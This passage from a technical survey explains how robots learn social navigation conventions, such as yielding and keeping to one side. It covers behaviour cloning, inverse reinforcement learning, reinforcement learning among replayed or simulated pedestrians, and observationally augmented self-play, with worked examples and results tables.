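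The best evidence that de Haan and colleagues cite for this outside artificial examples is an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game. Two networks with the same design learned from the same kind of demonstrations, but only one received the car's recent path. The network with the path predicted held-out human actions better, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better), but it drove worse, covering 145 units of distance against 269 and averaging 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision figures vary widely between runs. Ordinary overfitting would not explain the result, because an overfitted network should also do worse on held-out recordings.

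As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose finding out by experiment which cues matter. They split the observation into separate factors and train one network that can act with any combination of them hidden. To choose between the resulting versions, they either ask an expert about situations in which the versions disagree, or run the versions and compare their rewards. In a simulated corridor, running the versions would mean hiding the other person's sidestep from the robot and seeing whether it gets past more people. On two simple control tasks, this approach recovered most of the lost performance within tens of trials. But the researchers tested their remedy only on simple control tasks and Atari games, and it worked less well when the factors were mixed together, as they are in a raw camera image.

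*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a different kind of experiment, which needs neither rewards nor further questions to the expert. It varies the state from which demonstrations start and uses the results to decide which observations to hide from the learner. This would suit a simulator, where engineers can choose where everyone starts, but the paper's two tasks are balancing a pole and reaching with an arm. Both remedies require new experiments, because more recordings of the same kind would contain the same misleading cue.

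### Agents trained on people in a virtual house

DeepMind's work from 2020 and 2021 shows how far copying could go with a lot of data. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, pairs of people controlled robot figures in a virtual playroom whose furniture and toys changed each time. One player, the setter, received a prompt such as "ask the other player to lift something", looked around and typed an instruction in their own words. The other player, the solver, tried to carry it out. DeepMind collected 610,608 episodes of up to two minutes each, about two years of play in total, with more than 320,000 different instructions.

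The agents saw a colour image of 96 by 72 pixels and the typed text, and controlled the figure much as the players did. DeepMind trained several versions. The simplest was trained only to copy people's actions. Others were also trained to judge whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode, which encouraged them to connect words with objects. The most elaborate versions also practised, with one copy of the agent giving instructions to another. Their reward came from a second network, the discriminator, which learned to distinguish recordings of people from recordings of the agent. In this technique, called generative adversarial imitation learning, the agent earns more reward the more human its behaviour looks to the discriminator. In the best version, half of the practice episodes used instructions replayed from human setters.

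Human raters judged whether each solver had done what the setter asked.

| Solver | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 20% |
| Cloning and matching words to images | 37% |
| The same, with practice for the discriminator's reward | 47% |
| The same, with replayed human instructions | 57% |
| People | Over 90% |

Cloning alone worked poorly here, even with two years of data. The agents that practised were better at the tasks than the purely cloned ones, but worse at predicting held-out human actions. As in the driving game, accuracy on recordings was a poor guide to performance.

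The best agent did slightly better with live human partners, at 59 per cent. DeepMind suggests that these partners may have responded to the agent's position, for example by staying out of its way. If so, part of the agent's score came from people accommodating it.

The sequel, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), used longer episodes in a house with several rooms, totalling 2.94 years of play. It dropped the discriminator and went back to cloning with the word-and-image task. The agent committed to eight movements at a time instead of choosing each one from a fresh image. It succeeded in over 70 per cent of live interactions with people who were not trying to make it fail, about three quarters of the rate that people achieved in the same role. The agent could not follow instructions containing the verb "to clear", which was missing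 from its data, but it learned to clear a table from about one hour of new demonstrations.

In 2022, DeepMind added reinforcement learning from people's judgements of the agent's behaviour. Its SIMA agents, released in 2024 and 2025, learned partly from recordings of people playing commercial video games, and the 2025 version is built around the Gemini language model. The 2020 and 2021 results are therefore mainly of historical interest as a measure of what agents can do. They also provide little evidence about social conventions, because the raters assessed whether the agent had lifted the right object or answered the question correctly, and did not score whether it stood too close or pushed through a door first.

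### Estimating a reward from behaviour

The discriminator's reward changes as the agent changes, so it is not a fixed description of what people want. Inverse reinforcement learning in the stricter sense is meant to find such a description. It starts with behaviour and finds a reward that would explain it, which reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is given and the policy has to be found.

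In the classic version, engineers choose a list of features, such as how close a path comes to other people and how long it is. The reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features, and the task is to find the weights. People do not always take the best path, so the method has to allow for variation. The usual solution is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008. It assumes that

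P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z

where f(path) is the list of features, w is the list of weights and Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible paths. A path whose reward is higher by one is about 2.7 times as likely.

Training compares two averages for each feature, one over the paths that people took and one over the paths that the formula predicts. If people keep farther from others than the formula predicts, training increases the penalty for closeness. It stops when the averages match, which is why the procedure is called feature matching. Of the many probability distributions that would match these averages, the one in the formula has the highest entropy, so it spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow and adds as few assumptions as possible beyond them.

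For example, suppose people can take three paths past somebody who is reading a noticeboard. Closeness is the distance by which a path comes inside 1.2 metres of the reader, and detour is the extra distance walked.

| Path | Closeness (metres) | Detour (metres) | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 0.8 | 0 | 10% |
| Swing out | 0.4 | 0.2 | 70% |
| Go around a bench | 0 | 0.8 | 20% |

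The average closeness among these people is 0.36 metres and the average detour is 0.30. With both weights at zero, the formula makes the three paths equally likely and predicts averages of 0.40 and 0.33. Both predictions are too high, so training penalises both features, ending at about 8.9 per metre of closeness and 8.0 per metre of detour. The rewards for the three paths are then −7.1, −5.2 and −6.4, and the formula gives them probabilities of 10, 70 and 20 per cent, as observed.

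The weights can predict behaviour in places the recordings do not cover. In an open lobby, swinging out might add 0.05 metres to the path, and keeping the full 1.2 metres might add only 0.1. With the same weights, the formula predicts that 96 per cent of people will keep the full distance. A cloned policy has learned to pass at 0.8 metres, as people usually do in the recordings, and it may well keep doing so where there is plenty of room.

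An early application to robots among pedestrians is *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Henrik Kretzschmar and colleagues at the University of Freiburg. They fitted feature weights to the way people make room for each other. Their model covers both which side people pass on and how their exact paths vary, so it can represent a group's preference for one side, which the social force model does not include. They also ran the method on a real robot among people in an office. The researchers still had to choose the features, and the weights cannot express anything the features leave out.

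### Learning to yield at a doorway

More recent work replaces the list of features with a neural network that calculates the reward directly from an image. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a doorway in a photorealistic simulator. A robot and a person start on opposite sides, and only one can go through at a time.

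The network takes as input an overhead view of the scene, the recent paths of the robot and the person, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal. It assigns a reward to each cell of a six-by-six-metre grid. The robot plans a path through the cells with high rewards and updates it every 0.2 seconds, and ORCA turns the path into movement. Training adjusts the network to bring the path that follows from its rewards closer to the path that a human expert took.

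To get more out of only 15 demonstrations, the researchers added artificial paths that start near the expert's and marked the places where the expert had stopped for at least three seconds, so that the robot could learn to wait. The added paths created isolated peaks in the reward where the robot could get stuck, so the researchers also penalised large differences between neighbouring cells.

They tested four robots on 13 new combinations of starting points and goals in the same scene, with five runs of each.

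| Robot | Result |
|---|---|
| ORCA with a shortest-path planner | Succeeded only in the 3 combinations without a deadlock |
| ORCA with a rule to retreat to its starting point after a deadlock | About 82% success |
| Learned reward without smoothing | About 82% success |
| Learned reward with smoothing | About 92% success |

The robots with learned rewards moved out of the way and waited before a deadlock could form. The rule-based robot entered the deadlock and then backed out, which delayed the person by about 20 seconds and the robot by about 30. In two of the combinations, the rule-based robot usually failed because its starting point was in the person's way. The robots with learned rewards had an advantage here because they could pick a sensible place to wait.

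The study is small. The difference between 92 and 82 per cent is six or seven runs out of 65, and all 65 runs took place at one doorway. The simulated person had priority and never backed off, so yielding was always the right decision. The results therefore do not show whether the robot would recognise when it was its turn to go.

### What a reward adds, and why several rewards fit

A robot with an estimate of the reward can look for a way back when it ends up somewhere no demonstrator went, because it can still use the estimate to rank its options there. It can also outperform its demonstrators. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives the example of an agent that infers from a Go player's games that the aim is to win. With practice, that agent could learn more about playing well than the recorded games contain.

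If the robot's estimate of people's preferences is wrong, it will pursue the wrong aim in new places too. DeepMind's researchers warn that a discriminator can rely on trivial details, such as the colour of a patch of pixels in one episode. In a simple task with 40,498 human episodes, an agent trained on the discriminator's reward without cloning did not learn. Training on the cloning loss and the discriminator's reward together worked better than training on either alone.

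Even perfect recordings of people's behaviour do not determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every path equally good, so it is consistent with anything people do. If people always choose the best path, doubling all the reward weights does not change the predicted behaviour. The maximum-entropy formula removes these two ambiguities because it must also reproduce how often people take each path. It still cannot separate the effects of features that always occur together.

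Context often creates this problem. Malle and colleagues found that most prescriptions apply only in particular scenes, so a single set of weights for all scenes is likely to be wrong in most of them. In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Wang and colleagues instead estimate a separate reward for each norm and a function that sets how much each norm counts in the current context. For a domestic robot, a privacy norm might apply in the bathroom but not in the kitchen. One of their tests is a simulated cocktail party where a robot waiter should serve guests who want something and avoid the others. If each of ten guests can want a drink, a snack or nothing, there are 59,049 combinations, but the number of rewards to learn grows only in proportion to the number of guests.

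To keep the calculation manageable, Guo and colleagues assume that the robot's actions do not affect the context. This is reasonable when the context is the weather or a guest's thirst, but less so in a corridor, where the side a person takes depends partly on what the robot does.

The corridor also shows the most serious form of the ambiguity. Suppose all the demonstrations come from a building where people keep right. One reward that fits them gives a point for being on the right, and another gives a point for being on whichever side the other people use. Both predict the same behaviour in every recording, however many there are, and the maximum-entropy formula can divide the weight between them in any proportion. In a building where people keep left, only the second reward leads the robot to the correct side.

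Recordings from a building where people keep left would help show whether the demonstrators prefer the right side or prefer to do what others do. A learner that reasons explicitly about which rules the group shares could also distinguish the two. Flipping the original recordings from left to right would not answer the question, because it requires assuming that the same demonstrators would have kept left if everyone around them had, which is what the recordings were supposed to reveal.

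## Practising among simulated people

With reinforcement learning, the robot practises among simulated people and learns from the reward it earns, including when it makes mistakes. It does not need recordings of correct actions.

### An episode of practice

*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly typical set-up. Ten times a second, the robot receives a map of the ground within ten metres, the positions and velocities of up to 20 people, the position of its goal and its own previous action. The policy returns a forward speed and a turning rate. The episode ends when the robot reaches its goal, hits something or reaches the 18-second time limit.

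| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot comes within 0.3 metres of its goal | +5 |
| The robot hits a person or an obstacle | −5 |
| The robot gets one metre closer to its goal | +0.5 |
| A step of 0.1 seconds passes | −0.01 |
| The robot reverses at 1 m/s for one step | −0.05 |

Another small penalty discourages sudden changes of direction. The training objective is to maximise the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is 0.99. A reward ten seconds (100 steps) away is therefore weighted by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

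The training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). After each batch of practice, it compares what followed each action with what usually follows from that situation. It then makes actions that turned out better than usual more likely and the others less likely. It also limits how far one update can change the policy, so a few lucky episodes cannot undo what the robot has learned. Training took 100 million steps, equivalent to nearly four months of continuous driving, which the simulator ran in 26 hours.

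These numbers determine how much reward the robot loses by giving way. Suppose it is 7.5 metres from its goal and moving at 1.28 m/s when somebody steps out of a shop. Its discounted reward is about 5.2 if it drives on and arrives safely, and about 4.1 if it first waits for two seconds. The penalty for a collision is 5. Assuming that waiting removes the risk, it gives a higher expected reward only if driving on carries more than about an 11 per cent chance of a collision. Most of the reward lost by waiting comes from the discount, because everything the robot earns later arrives two seconds later. A designer who looked only at the penalty of 0.01 per step would put the loss at 0.2. The calculation does not include the other person's time.

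Many designers add a comfort term to the reward, usually a penalty that grows as the robot gets closer to a person. A few have also added a term for a particular social convention.

### Writing the side of the corridor into the reward

In an early example, *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) argued that it is hard to specify how people walk around each other but easy to specify what counts as a violation of social norms. Their basic reward covered reaching the goal quickly and avoiding collisions, and they added a fixed penalty whenever another agent was in the wrong place relative to the robot. To teach a robot to keep right, for example, they penalised it when an oncoming agent was one to four metres ahead and up to two metres to the robot's right, because the two were then about to pass on the left. Similar zones covered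 overtaking and crossing.

The agents practised with each other, all using the same policy. Chen and colleagues trained one version without the side rule, one with it and one with its mirror image. They tested each on 200 random encounters, balanced between left and right. The results for two agents were as follows.

| Policy | Kept right when passing | Overtook on the left | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
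| ORCA | 55% | 50% | 0.46 s |
| Trained without a side rule | 90% | 37% | 0.27 s |
| Trained to keep left | 2% | 14% | 0.30 s |
| Trained to keep right | 98% | 83% | 0.31 s |

In the version without a rule, nothing in the reward favoured a side, but the agents kept right in 90 per cent of passes, because agents that share a habit get past each other faster. This resembles a convention in Lewis's sense, since the opposite habit would have worked equally well. It differed from the human convention because the agents also tended to overtake on the right, whereas people who keep right usually overtake on the left. In an earlier version of the method, two agents of equal size and speed passed each other on the right, but two unequal ones passed on the left. Chen and colleagues found that such habits depended largely on the network's starting values and on which encounters came up in training.

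Even with the penalty, a robot could stay on the wrong side for a long time. Changing sides means taking a different path for many steps in a row, which random variation in single actions rarely produces. The researchers therefore flipped some of the practice paths from left to right before the robot learned from them. Without the flipped paths, some policies still passed on the wrong side after 2,000 episodes.

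They then drove a robot with the keep-right policy through a university building at 1.2 m/s, to ten random goals that were more than 50 metres apart on average. About ten people a minute came within two metres of it, and the safety driver never had to intervene. The researchers say it generally followed the keep-right rule, but they do not give a count. The robot's designers gave it this rule, so it did not learn the rule by observing people.

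### Comfort according to a formula or to people

Most comfort terms measure only distance. Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2023) object in *SocNavGym* that distance doesn't capture much of what bothers people. A robot may disturb someone more or less depending on whether it approaches from behind or from the front, and a robot that drives between two people in conversation disturbs both even if it stays outside their personal space.

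Kapoor and colleagues' simulator uses a neural network to penalise a robot for disturbing people. Researchers had previously trained the network to predict people's judgements of robots in various scenes. It takes in the positions and movements of everyone in the room, along with who is interacting with whom, and returns a score from 0 for extreme disturbance to 1 for none. The robot loses reward in proportion to how far the score falls below 1. Kapoor and colleagues compared this with a hand-written penalty that starts when the robot is 0.6 metres from a person and grows as it gets closer.

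The robot trained with each reward for 50,000 episodes in each of three simulated rooms, then completed 100 test episodes. The first room contained a plant and one person. The other two each had a standing group, a walking group and someone who might start or stop using a laptop. In the third room, people could also leave the walking group during an episode.

| Room | Comfort term | Collisions | Collisions with people | Timeouts |
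|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Hand-written | 9% | 2% | 10% |
| One person | Learned | 6% | 2% | 26% |
| Groups | Hand-written | 2% | 0% | 50% |
| Groups | Learned | 12% | 6% | 8% |
| Changing groups | Hand-written | 13% | 1% | 53% |
| Changing groups | Learned | 1% | 1% | 4% |

The robot with the learned term did clearly better in the third room, where the other robot ran out of time in more than half of the episodes. In the second room, it finished much more often but also hit people more often. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the learned reward produced more socially compliant behaviour. Their strongest evidence is a large improvement in the comfort score, but that score comes from the same network that supplied the reward, so some improvement is almost guaranteed. The robot's better results on the hand-written comfort score in all three rooms are more informative. But both scores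 appear to add up over an episode, which favours a robot that finishes early. Having people rate both robots would be a fairer test.

### Finding and following a person

In *Habitat 3.0*, Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023) gave a robot a different job, which was to find a person walking around a simulated home and then follow them, facing them from one to two metres away. The person took the shortest path to one random point after another and ignored the robot. The robot had a depth camera, a detector for whether the person was in view, and a sensor that always gave the person's distance and direction, even through walls.

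After 200 million steps of practice, the robot found the person in 97 per cent of episodes in unfamiliar homes. It followed them properly for 44 per cent of the time that an ideal follower could have managed. A hand-programmed robot with a map of the home scored 100 and 51 per cent. Episodes lasted a minute at most, and both robots collided with the person in about half of them.

Puig and colleagues also report that the robot learned to back away and make room in narrow spaces, and they describe this yielding as emergent. That description is doubtful because the designers rewarded the robot for moving away from people who came too close. When the robot is less than a metre from the person, it earns reward for increasing the distance. Between one and two metres away, it earns 2 points per step, plus up to 3 more for facing the person. The designers did not specify how to back out of a doorway,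 though, and the robot had to learn manoeuvres such as a three-point turn.

A second task in the same simulator provides better evidence. The robot and a simulated person had to put two objects in their places, and the reward depended on task progress, elapsed time and collisions, but not on the distance between them. Whenever they came within 1.5 metres of each other, the simulator interrupted the robot and made it choose its next action again. The robot often chose to reverse and let the person pass. In a version trained without simple moves such as reversing, collisions rose from 12 to 32 per cent of episodes, but the success rate also rose, from 78 to 86 per cent, because the robot no longer spent time making way. The robot therefore learned to give way without a specific reward for doing so, though the collision penalty and the forced pause both encouraged it.

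This task also contained a coordination problem much like the one in the corridor game. With two objects to move, it hardly matters who takes which, as long as both partners don't go for the same one. A robot that had practised with a single partner succeeded in 98.5 per cent of episodes with that partner and 51 per cent with a mixed group of mostly unfamiliar ones. It had learned to take one of the objects, so it did well with partners who took the other and badly with the rest. A robot that had practised with three kinds of partner succeeded in 78 per cent of episodes with those partners and 72 per cent with the mixed group.

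With real people at the controls, the difference between the two robots mostly disappeared. Thirty participants completed every episode with either robot. They needed 1,253 steps on average when working alone, 937 with the robot trained on one partner and 1,015 with the other, and the gap between the robots was not statistically significant. As in the corridor, people made up for the robot's fixed habit. Puig and colleagues observed that they worked out what the robot would do and changed their own plans, or moved aside to let it pass.

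### Inferring movement from limited observations

A real robot would not have a sensor that locates people through walls. Without it, the Habitat robot found the person in only 76 per cent of episodes. In *Following the Human Thread in Social Navigation*, Scofano, Sampieri and colleagues (2024) trained a replacement for the sensor in two stages.

1. During practice, the simulator gives the robot the person's true positions over the last 0.8 seconds. A small network, the encoder, compresses them into 128 numbers, and the policy uses these along with the camera image. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so the numbers come to represent whatever about the person's movement helps the robot earn reward.
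2. The researchers then freeze the policy and hide the true positions. A second network learns to estimate the same 128 numbers from the robot's own recent observations and actions.

The finished robot found the person in 91 per cent of episodes and followed them for 39 per cent of the possible time, compared with 29 per cent for the Habitat robot without the sensor. It also collided more often, in 57 per cent of episodes compared with 48 per cent. Scofano and colleagues attribute this to the longer time it spent near the person, an average of 390 steps compared with 218. When they ended episodes after 400 steps of following, the collision rates were almost equal, at 39 and 38 per cent.

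The collision rate also depended heavily on how the simulated person moved. The rate fell from 57 to 37 per cent when the person used ORCA to avoid the robot, and to 13 per cent when the person walked at half speed. A collision rate from a simulator therefore reflects the behaviour of both the robot and the simulated people, so comparing rates between simulators can be misleading.

The method recovers how one person has just been moving, which helps a robot that has lost sight of them behind a wall, but the robot does not learn from it which side people in the building usually take.

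### Turning walking videos into practice

The people in Habitat walk between random points, so they have no habits for a robot to learn. Wang and colleagues instead based their simulated people on videos that tourists and enthusiasts film while walking through cities. They collected 44 videos from 29 cities and set aside 19 of them for testing, with no city in both groups. The rest yielded 33.8 hours of usable footage, which they cut into 6,075 episodes of 20 seconds containing about 91,000 pedestrian tracks.

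Existing neural networks did most of the work of converting the video for the simulator. One estimated the distance to everything in view and the camera's path, another marked the ground that a robot could drive on, and a tracker followed each person. The resulting map showed people as moving dots, so the simulator did not need to draw images. In each episode, the robot starts near the position of the person filming and has to reach a point about 15 metres further along that person's route. The recorded pedestrians repeat their paths whatever the robot does.

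The camera never captures the whole street, and the simulator treats unseen ground as free of obstacles. This could have let the robot take shortcuts through walls that the camera missed. On the test videos, the robot covered 15 per cent of its distance on unseen ground, compared with 11 per cent for the person filming. A version with a penalty for unseen ground reduced the robot's share only slightly and succeeded less often, so shortcuts probably explain little of the robot's success.

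The fully trained policy reached its goal in 92.6 per cent of 2,155 test episodes and hit a person in 3.7 per cent. On average, it spent a quarter of a second per episode within 1.2 metres of anyone.

To compare training methods, the researchers trained several versions for 30 million steps each. A policy that only imitated the person filming succeeded in 55.3 per cent of test episodes, and one that practised from scratch succeeded in 91.4 per cent. Imitation followed by practice gave 90.0 per cent, so adding demonstrations did not improve the result. Wang and colleagues suggest that imitation alone did worse because mistakes and recoveries occur only in practice, an explanation that fits the results on behaviour cloning.

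The demonstrations were also a poor model for this test. When the researchers moved the simulated robot exactly along the filmed path, it passed the simulator's collision checks in only 72 per cent of episodes. The people filming presumably collided with others much less often than that, so the robot's larger body and errors in the reconstruction probably turned near passes into collisions. A perfect imitator would therefore have scored about 72 per cent, and the 36-point gap overstates the advantage of practice over good demonstrations.

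The success rate rose from 81.8 per cent with a quarter of the training videos to 88.2 per cent with half. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer collisions with people.

### Replayed, predicted and social-force pedestrians

Wang and colleagues also trained policies in the same streets with two kinds of reactive pedestrian. One kind used the social force model, which pulled each pedestrian towards their recorded path. The other used Trajectron++, retrained on the walking videos. The table gives success rates and, in brackets, the share of episodes that ended in a collision with a person.

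| Trained among | Tested among replayed pedestrians | Tested among Trajectron++ pedestrians | Tested among social-force pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed pedestrians | 91.4% (4.4%) | 91.9% (4.1%) | 93.4% (1.8%) |
| Trajectron++ pedestrians | 90.0% (5.7%) | 91.3% (5.2%) | 93.3% (2.3%) |
| Social-force pedestrians | 75.6% (21.1%) | 75.5% (21.8%) | 88.7% (7.6%) |

They then moved all three policies to Arena, where the streets were new to them and a social force model controlled the pedestrians. Each policy had 200 million steps of training and was tested in 160 scenarios with up to 14 people. The replay-trained policy succeeded in 81.2 per cent of them, the Trajectron++ policy in 70.0 and the social-force policy in 58.1. The best of three existing planners, HEIGHT, reached 75.0 per cent. With 160 scenarios, chance could explain the replay-trained policy's lead over HEIGHT, but not its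 lead over the social-force policy. Every robot in this test received the pedestrians' true positions, so the scores do not reflect errors in detecting people.

Finally, the researchers put two of the policies on a four-legged robot and staged five kinds of encounter with real people, indoors and outdoors. The replay-trained policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, the Trajectron++ policy in 15, and a standard planner that treated people as stationary obstacles in 8. The difference between 19 and 15 could easily be due to chance, but the result shows that a policy trained entirely among people who never react can work near people who do, at least in staged encounters.

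### Two puzzling results

Training among social-force pedestrians produced the worst policy in every simulated test, even when the test pedestrians followed the same model. Wang and colleagues say only that varied recorded movement seems more useful than a model of how people react. Their figures suggest a more specific explanation, though this is an inference.

The replay-trained robot hit people in 4.4 per cent of episodes when the simulated pedestrians ignored it, and in 1.8 per cent when they followed the social force model. The robot's policy was the same in both cases, so the social-force pedestrians must have prevented more than half of the collisions. A robot that practises among them may learn to rely on people avoiding it and leave too small a margin, which results in a collision when a person reacts late or has no room to dodge. Among social-force pedestrians, the robot that had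 trained with them spent 0.59 seconds per episode within 1.2 metres of someone, compared with 0.18 seconds for the replay-trained robot. Trajectron++ pedestrians prevented hardly any collisions, and training among them did little harm in these streets.

This explanation is incomplete. Among social-force pedestrians, the replay-trained policy reached its goal more often and had fewer collisions than the policy trained with these pedestrians, so it would probably have earned more reward there. Training with social-force pedestrians evidently did not find the best available policy, perhaps because collisions were too rare during training for the robot to learn much from them.

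Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trajectron++ policy performed worse in Arena because a learned predictor may smooth away rare kinds of encounter and accumulate errors as it runs, whereas a recording keeps the original movements.

The other puzzling result came from a version trained with an extra penalty for being close to people. The penalty was 0.1 per step within 0.45 metres of somebody and fell gradually to zero at 1.2 metres. Collisions with people rose from 4.4 to 11.5 per cent. Time within 1.2 metres, which the penalty was meant to reduce, rose from 0.19 to 0.42 seconds per episode. The researchers do not explain these results.

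A plausible guess is that the penalty discouraged waiting. Replayed pedestrians follow their recorded paths however close these come to a stationary robot, so a robot that stops for a group is penalised for everyone who brushes past. Hurrying through shortens the exposure but leaves less time to avoid a mistake. Colliding to end the episode and stop the penalties is unlikely to have become worthwhile, because the robot would have to spend five seconds at very close range to lose the 5 points deducted for a collision.

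The result could also come from an unlucky training run, since the reported margins of error cover only the choice of test episodes. But with the other design changes, such as a narrower field of view, the rate of collisions with people was between 4.5 and 5.4 per cent, so 11.5 per cent stands out. Repeating the training several times and measuring how fast the robot moves near people would help settle this. Until then, designers should not assume that a penalty for closeness will make a robot keep its distance.

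### Safe passage without etiquette

Wang and colleagues' reward included no conventions about sides, queues or turns, and it did not count delays to other people. Replayed pedestrians cannot be delayed, so the robot lost no reward in training for moves that would have forced real people to slow down. The high success rates are therefore evidence that the robot can get past people safely, but not yet that it has learned any etiquette.

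The tests were no stricter about keeping a polite distance. In Arena, where runs lasted about 46 seconds, the best policy spent 10.6 seconds per run within 1.2 metres of a person and 2.1 seconds within 0.45 metres. With real people, a trial counted as a success if the robot stayed at least 0.3 metres away, a distance well inside Hall's intimate zone. The people were not asked how they felt about the robot's distance.

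The robot may still have picked up a convention by accident, since keeping to the usual side of a busy pavement would have saved time and prevented collisions. But the training videos came from 12 cities, where people may not all keep to the same side, and the researchers did not record which side the robot took. Mirroring the test videos would show whether it changes sides.

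## Working out which convention a group follows

A robot that practises only with copies of itself can get very good at passing them and still keep to the wrong side when it meets people. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, settled on a side largely by chance. To match a particular group, a robot needs some information about that group. It can use a few recorded actions to guide its practice, or work out which rule best explains what it sees.

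### Why self-play can find the wrong convention

Self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, has produced excellent Go players, but Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, explain why that success does not carry over to conventions. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, any equilibrium strategy is safe against every opponent, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium training finds. In a coordination game, an agent earns the equilibrium payoff only if its partners play the same equilibrium. Agents that learn together always play the same one, but they may later meet strangers who play another.

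The equilibrium that training reaches depends on where it starts. The starting points that lead to a given convention make up its basin of attraction. Suppose a corridor has five narrow places and a robot has to keep to one side throughout. Its simulated partner starts with a random habit at each place, and happens to keep right at two and left at three. The robot's best response is to keep left. The partner's best response to that is to keep left everywhere, and neither changes after that.

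A single observation can change which convention the pair settles on. Suppose an engineer has seen real people keep right at one of the three places where the partner started on the left, and changes the partner's starting habit there to match. The partner now starts on the right at three places, so the robot keeps right, and the partner follows.

Lerer and Peysakhovich proved a general version of this for games where players always settle eventually and where moving one player closer to a convention moves the other's best response closer too. In such games, starting from observed actions never shrinks the basin of the convention they came from, and some observations enlarge it. The proof assumes that observations affect only the starting point. If the engineer instead forced the partner to keep right at one place throughout training, the pair could settle on a mixture in which the partner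 keeps right there and left everywhere else.

### Self-play with a few observations

Engineers can't set a neural network's starting action in one situation without affecting its actions in others. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore add the observations to the training objective, in a method they call observationally augmented self-play. Each agent minimises

L = −(expected reward) − λ Σ log π(a | s)

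where the sum runs over the recorded situations s and actions a for that agent, and π(a | s) is the probability that its policy gives to the recorded action. The second term is the behaviour-cloning loss, and λ sets its weight. (The paper prints a plus sign before λ, which would penalise agreement with the recordings if the formula is a loss.) The researchers set λ to 1. Reducing it to zero during training would guarantee that the extra term leaves no new equilibria behind, but they found that a fixed value worked in practice.

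Early in training, when the agents have no habits yet, driving on either side of the road earns the same reward, so a slight bias towards the recorded behaviour can determine which side they choose. After that, the reward for coordinating strengthens the habit and extends it to situations outside the recordings.

The researchers tested the method in three games. In each, they trained a group, recorded some of its actions, trained a newcomer separately with those recordings, and then put the newcomer into the group.

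| Game | What the group has to agree on | Self-play alone | Cloning alone | Self-play with observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Which side of the road to use | Matched the group only by chance | Poor with 20 observations | Good with 20 observations |
| Language | Which symbol stands for which landmark | Poor with an unfamiliar partner | Good for the speaker, very poor for the listener | Good with relatively few observations |
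| Stag Hunt | Whether to hunt together or forage alone | Never learned to hunt together | Poor | Often learned to hunt with a moderate number |

In the traffic game, ten agents drove around a grid and could see only their immediate surroundings. They earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. A newcomer given 20 observations, two for each agent, drove on the correct side. These were far too few to learn to drive from. The newcomer learned that through practice and needed the observations only to choose a side.

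The language game has many more possible conventions. A speaker who knows which of three landmarks is the goal sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go to that landmark. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark. Cloning was enough for the speaker, which only has to learn three pairings, but the listener also has to learn to move. With fewer than 1,024 observations, cloned listeners scored too low to appear on the paper's chart.

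In the Stag Hunt, a plant is worth 1 point to whoever reaches it, while a stag is worth 5 points to each player, but only if both reach it at once. Hunting rarely earns points while the partner is still bad at it, so self-play always ended in foraging. The researchers had to change the rewards to train hunters for the test. Many newcomers given observations of those hunters then adopted the hunting convention, which was better for both players.

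All the partners in the tests were trained agents that kept closely to an equilibrium. No people took part, and people follow their conventions less strictly. The newcomer learned the group's convention as a fixed habit, so if the group later changed its convention, engineers would have to collect new observations and train the newcomer again.

### Keeping self-play close to human driving

*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) cites Lerer and Peysakhovich's method and applies a similar idea to driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) extends this idea by training each agent to stay close to an anchor, which is a policy cloned from human driving. Lerer and Peysakhovich's extra term applies only in the recorded situations, whereas an anchor gives a probability for every action in any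 situation. Like any cloned policy, the anchor is less reliable in situations that human drivers never got into.

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved from its anchor is the KL divergence, which is zero when both give the same probabilities to every action and grows as those probabilities differ more. Suppose the anchor moves right in 90 per cent of encounters and left in the rest. In one common form, the divergence is 0.51 for a policy that moves right half the time and 1.76 for one that moves right only 10 per cent of the time.

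The agents became about equally good at completing their drives with or without an anchor. Without one, however, their choice of actions moved steadily further from human driving as training went on. Their success at driving among copies of themselves therefore did not reveal that they were becoming less like the human drivers they would have to share a road with.

The paper also compares how often an agent causes collisions when driving with copies of itself and when driving with replayed human drivers. A private convention should widen the gap between these two rates, because it works only among copies. But replayed drivers cannot react to the agent, so not all of the gap comes from conventions.

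### Inferring a rule from what people do

A robot that keeps track of possible rules can update its estimate while it works, without further training. Suppose it considers it equally likely that the people in a building have a keep-right rule and that they have none. Under the rule, each person passes on the right with a probability of 95 per cent, and without it, with a probability of 50 per cent. After four people pass on the right, Bayes' rule gives

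P(rule | four right) = (0.5 × 0.95⁴) / (0.5 × 0.95⁴ + 0.5 × 0.5⁴) ≈ 0.93

Each pass on the right multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 1.9, and each pass on the left divides them by ten. If the fifth person keeps left, the probability falls to about 57 per cent. This calculation assumes that the passes are independent, but four people walking in single file may all have kept right because the first one did. Their four passes should then count for little more than one pass.

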